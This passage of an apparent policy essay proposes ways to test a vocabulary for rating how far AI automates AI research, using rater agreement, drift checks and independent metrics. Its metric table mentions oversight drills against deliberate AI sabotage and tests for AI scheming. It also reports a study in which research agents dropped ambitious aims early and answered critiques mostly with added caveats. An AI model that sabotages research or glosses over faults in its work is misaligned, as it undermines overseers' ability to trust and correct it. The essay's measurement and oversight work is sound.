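These are raw agreement percentages, so their meaning depends on how the ratings are spread across levels. If raters put 45% of tasks at one level, 45% at another and 10% at a third, 75% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.57. If they put 80% at one level, 15% at another and 5% at a third, the same 75% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.25.

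The 90.8% also doesn't show that independent raters agree, because the models had read one another's arguments by then. The paper describes this exchange in two ways. In one passage, each model sees the labels and reasoning of all three models, and in another it sees only the reasoning of the other two. This matters because a model that sees the labels can simply join the majority.

The models agreed most on the scale for rules, at 98.3%, but comparisons with outside records were less reassuring. The models detected a professional or legal restriction in only four of ten occupations that have professional certification but no state licence. The sample is small, and certification is hard to infer from a task description. Still, models trained on similar data can share a mistake that more discussion between them will not correct.

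Two other findings from the study are useful for anyone using AI models to rate research work. The models tended to rate ordinary tasks in prestigious jobs as difficult, such as a surgeon's dictation of notes, so the instructions had to warn against this. A rater model might similarly overrate AI's part in an impressive project. Compound tasks also produced unstable ratings, because the models had to guess how to weigh the parts. For example, "Diagnose and repair heating systems" combines manual work with reasoning that needs no physical contact. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga therefore split 18,796 tasks into the 23,850 pairs. A test of Epoch AI's list could look for the same persistent disagreement about a task to find entries that need splitting.

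### The same records rated by everyone

The central part of the proposed test gives all raters the same evidence. An evaluator draws 300 records of finished research work from each of two companies and removes company names, dates and the names of AI models. Four groups then rate every record from 0 to 5 under one rulebook:

- staff at the company that did the work, but not on the project;
- staff at the other company;
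- the outside evaluator's own staff;
- at least three AI models from different developers.

Every group has at least two raters, and nobody discusses a record until all the ratings are in. The evaluator publishes agreement within each group as well as between groups. If a company's staff disagree with each other, the rulebook is unclear. If they agree with each other but not with the evaluator, they may share a rating habit or a stake in the result.

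Companies are unlikely to show competitors their confidential work. Staff from other companies could instead rate old records or logs from open-source projects, while the evaluator and AI models rate recent records on the company's own computers. This would weaken the test, because old or public work may be easier to rate. The blinding will also be imperfect. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga mention evidence that models can recognise one another's style, so a Claude model may recognise when it is rating Claude.

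Every record leaves out some of the evidence. After the ratings are complete, the evaluator should interview the people behind a random 60 of the 600 records and ask what they decided, rejected or corrected without writing it down. If the interviews often lower a task's rating from level 4 to level 3, the records make AI look more independent than it was, and even perfect agreement between raters would not correct this.

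To detect drift, the evaluator keeps 100 records as a fixed set and mixes them, unmarked, into every later round. The work in these records never changes, so any change in their ratings must come from the raters. Suppose a company's figure rises from 30% to 45% between two rounds, while the share of the fixed set rated at level 4 rises from 30% to 38%. About half of the company's apparent rise could be drift. The evidence for drift is stronger if eight records moved up and none moved down, which would be unlikely by chance, than if 14 moved up and six moved down.

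AI models are convenient for this purpose because they can rate a record again without remembering their earlier answer. But companies retire and replace models, so the old and new versions should both rate the fixed set before a switch. Human raters may remember striking cases, so the evaluator should use some new raters in each round.

### Two companies' figures

The crossed ratings can show why two published figures differ. Suppose Aster and Birch, the invented companies from the example about EU reports, get these results for the share of work that AI leads.

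| | Rated by Aster | Rated by Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Aster's records | 35% | 25% |
| Birch's records | 36% | 26% |

Both companies' raters find slightly more AI leadership at Birch. Yet Aster would publish 35% and Birch 26%, because Aster's raters give level 4 more readily. Readers would wrongly conclude that AI does more of the research at Aster. If the two companies' raters agreed about both sets of records, the nine-point gap would reflect a real difference in the work.

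A company can compare itself with others through the evaluator without exchanging records. If Aster's raters give 35% where the evaluator gives 28%, and Birch's give 26% where the evaluator gives 27%, readers can compare the companies using the evaluator's figures. They also need to know that both companies weighted tasks the same way, because different weights could create another gap between the figures.

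### Fourteen independent measures

Raters could agree perfectly and still all be wrong about how much AI has changed the work. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects on progress and human oversight. The last column gives their view of how feasible each metric is.

| Metric | What it records | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas | High |
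| 2. Comparison trials | Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Moderate |
| 3. Oversight drills | Share of deliberate sabotage by AI that the company's checks catch | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency to scheme, sabotage or cheat | High |
| 5. Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high |
| 6. Staff survey | AI use and perceived productivity gain for each kind of task | High |
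| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run | Low to moderate |
| 8. Researchers' time | Share of time spent on each activity | Moderate |
| 9. Defects | Faults in AI's work, by amount of human review | Low to moderate |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research work | Low to moderate |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high |
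| 12. Use of computing power | Split between research activities | Relatively straightforward |
| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Relatively straightforward |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Among the easiest to start with |

The most direct way to check a rating is to compare it with the permission list. If a company rates a task at level 5 but its own rules require a person to approve one of the steps, either the rating is wrong or staff are ignoring the rules. A less direct check is how researchers spend their time. When "write experiment code" moves from level 3 to level 4, people should spend less time writing code and closely directing the agents that write it. If nothing changes over the next few months, the higher rating probably means little.

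Other metrics, such as headcount and capital share, could mislead a tester. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable until automation is complete, so a company may hire more researchers as AI improves, rather than fewer. Capital share could rise just because chips became more expensive. Because almost any result could otherwise count as support, the tester should write down before seeing the data which metrics ought to move with which ratings, and in which direction.

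The paper's suggested categories for the staff survey combine designing and running experiments, while its categories for time tracking separate them. A company that adopted both metrics as written could not compare perceived gains with hours worked for either activity, but it could if both metrics used one task list. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare progress in safety research with progress in capabilities research. A list that puts coding for both kinds of research under the same task would need an extra label to support that comparison.

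### Agents on unpublished research questions

In a different kind of check, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, experts judge a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question of each of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

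The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions close to the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both runs ended with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. AI reviewers identified many of the faults the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all of these failures.

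These cases are a useful test of a task list. Raters who break the two projects into Epoch AI's tasks should give high ratings for building and running experiments, and low ratings for deciding what evidence would settle a question and when to start again. If the ratings are similar across all these tasks, the list does not capture the main finding.

The cases also show that automation ratings can be misleading because the scale does not measure quality. The agents did each project from start to finish without human involvement, which matches the wording of level 5, but the experts found the result unacceptable. A rulebook could prevent such a rating with a rule that a task counts as done only if the person responsible for it would accept the output.

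Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The method is still useful because evaluators can repeat it with new unpublished papers, but it measures capability rather than use. A company's rating of level 2 could therefore be correct even for a task that agents do well in a shadow evaluation.

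### What readers learn from a better format

Researchers have tested redesigned documents on readers, but not yet a task vocabulary. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short card with a full report, using 235 readers in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. The documents described two hypothetical AI systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a licence plate detector. Each person read the card for one system and the report for the other, and after each document wrote an email for or against the system.

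Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails written with the card averaged 3.33, compared with 2.12 for those written with the report. People also finished sooner with the card. Compliance experts, for example, took about seven and a half minutes, compared with ten with the report. But some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision.

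The grades reflect how well people argued, since the study had no correct answer about whether to adopt either system. To earn the top grade, an email had to give varied arguments about topics like risks, data, benefits and mitigations, which are also sections of the card. A participant could therefore do well by working through the card in order. Bogucka and colleagues report 85% agreement between the two graders, again without correcting for chance.

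A smaller study supports even weaker conclusions. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, asked 23 practitioners to compare existing documentation for three AI models with a version in a new eight-part format. Participants preferred the new version in 58 of 62 choices for quick understanding and in 61 of 63 choices about which version they would consult. All 23 agreed that the new structure makes comparison easier. But the researchers did not randomise the order, time the tasks or check whether participants had understood the models correctly, and they describe the study as a pilot.

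A study of a task vocabulary should ask questions that have known answers, which the crossed ratings would supply. It would randomly assign readers to receive two companies' reports written either in ordinary prose or with task names, levels and evidence rules. Readers would say which company's agents led more of the debugging, how sure they were, and whether the reports allowed a comparison. With one question per reader, the study would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60% to 75%.

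The test should include some pairs that can't be compared, for example because one company rated logs and the other surveyed its staff. The most harmful outcome would be for shared labels to make readers confident about such pairs. Besides the general public, participants should include regulators and staff who make safety decisions, because these readers are the most likely to act on the ratings.

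### Room for gaming

The proposed exercise measures how much a company could change its reported share of AI-led work without changing its research. Two teams receive the same 300 records and the same rulebook. One team has to produce the highest share of AI-led work that it can defend, and the other the lowest. If they arrive at 37% and 18%, the rulebook leaves 19 percentage points to the company's discretion, and a reported rise from 22% to 30% could come entirely from applying the rules differently. The organisers should then examine which choices produced the gap and write rules for those cases.

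This exercise would not detect a company that selects favourable evidence before anyone rates it. Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only those that are accepted. The evaluator should therefore draw the sample from a complete index of the work, and the company should fix the period and the task definitions in advance.

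Chan and colleagues suspect that individual researchers may understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. Anonymous answers would reduce this pressure, and the evaluator could compare them with the agents' logs. Managers might press researchers to overstate AI's part if bonuses or budgets depended on the use of AI, which is a good reason not to tie either to the ratings.

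### Results that would count as failure

The tester should publish its thresholds before collecting any data. The figures below are proposals without an established basis in research on AI.

| Question | Failure | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10% of sampled research time fits no task, or the missing work includes major decisions | Add tasks and sample again |
| Agreement | Kappa for "AI leads" is below 0.6 among trained raters working separately | Rewrite the boundary, or merge levels 3 and 4 |
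| Drift | The fixed set moves in one direction by more than chance would explain | Rate earlier rounds again before publishing a trend |
| Two companies | Exchanging raters changes a company's figure by more than five points | Publish the figures without ranking the companies |
| Independent measures | Ratings contradict permission lists, or higher ratings come with no predicted change in the work | Check the evidence rule for the tasks concerned |
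| Readers | No gain in correct answers, or more confident comparisons of figures that do not match | Change the format or drop the headline figure |
| Gaming | The range of defensible figures is wider than the change being reported | Tighten the rulebook and let an outsider draw the sample |

A vocabulary that fails one of these tests could still be useful for another purpose. If raters within a company agree with each other but not with raters at another company, the company can track its own trend, but a regulator should not use the figures to compare developers. A vocabulary may also fail for only some of its tasks. If raters reached a kappa of 0.8 for fixing bugs but 0.3 for choosing experiments, the company could publish a level for the first task and a range for the second.

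A developer could start alone by testing coverage and agreement among its own staff, which requires no outside access and could take only weeks. If half of the tasks fail at that stage, the developer can postpone the more demanding comparisons until it has a better list. The crossed ratings require an evaluator that both companies trust with their records. A regulator with the necessary powers could require companies to take part and could keep the fixed set itself, so that no company learns which records it contains.
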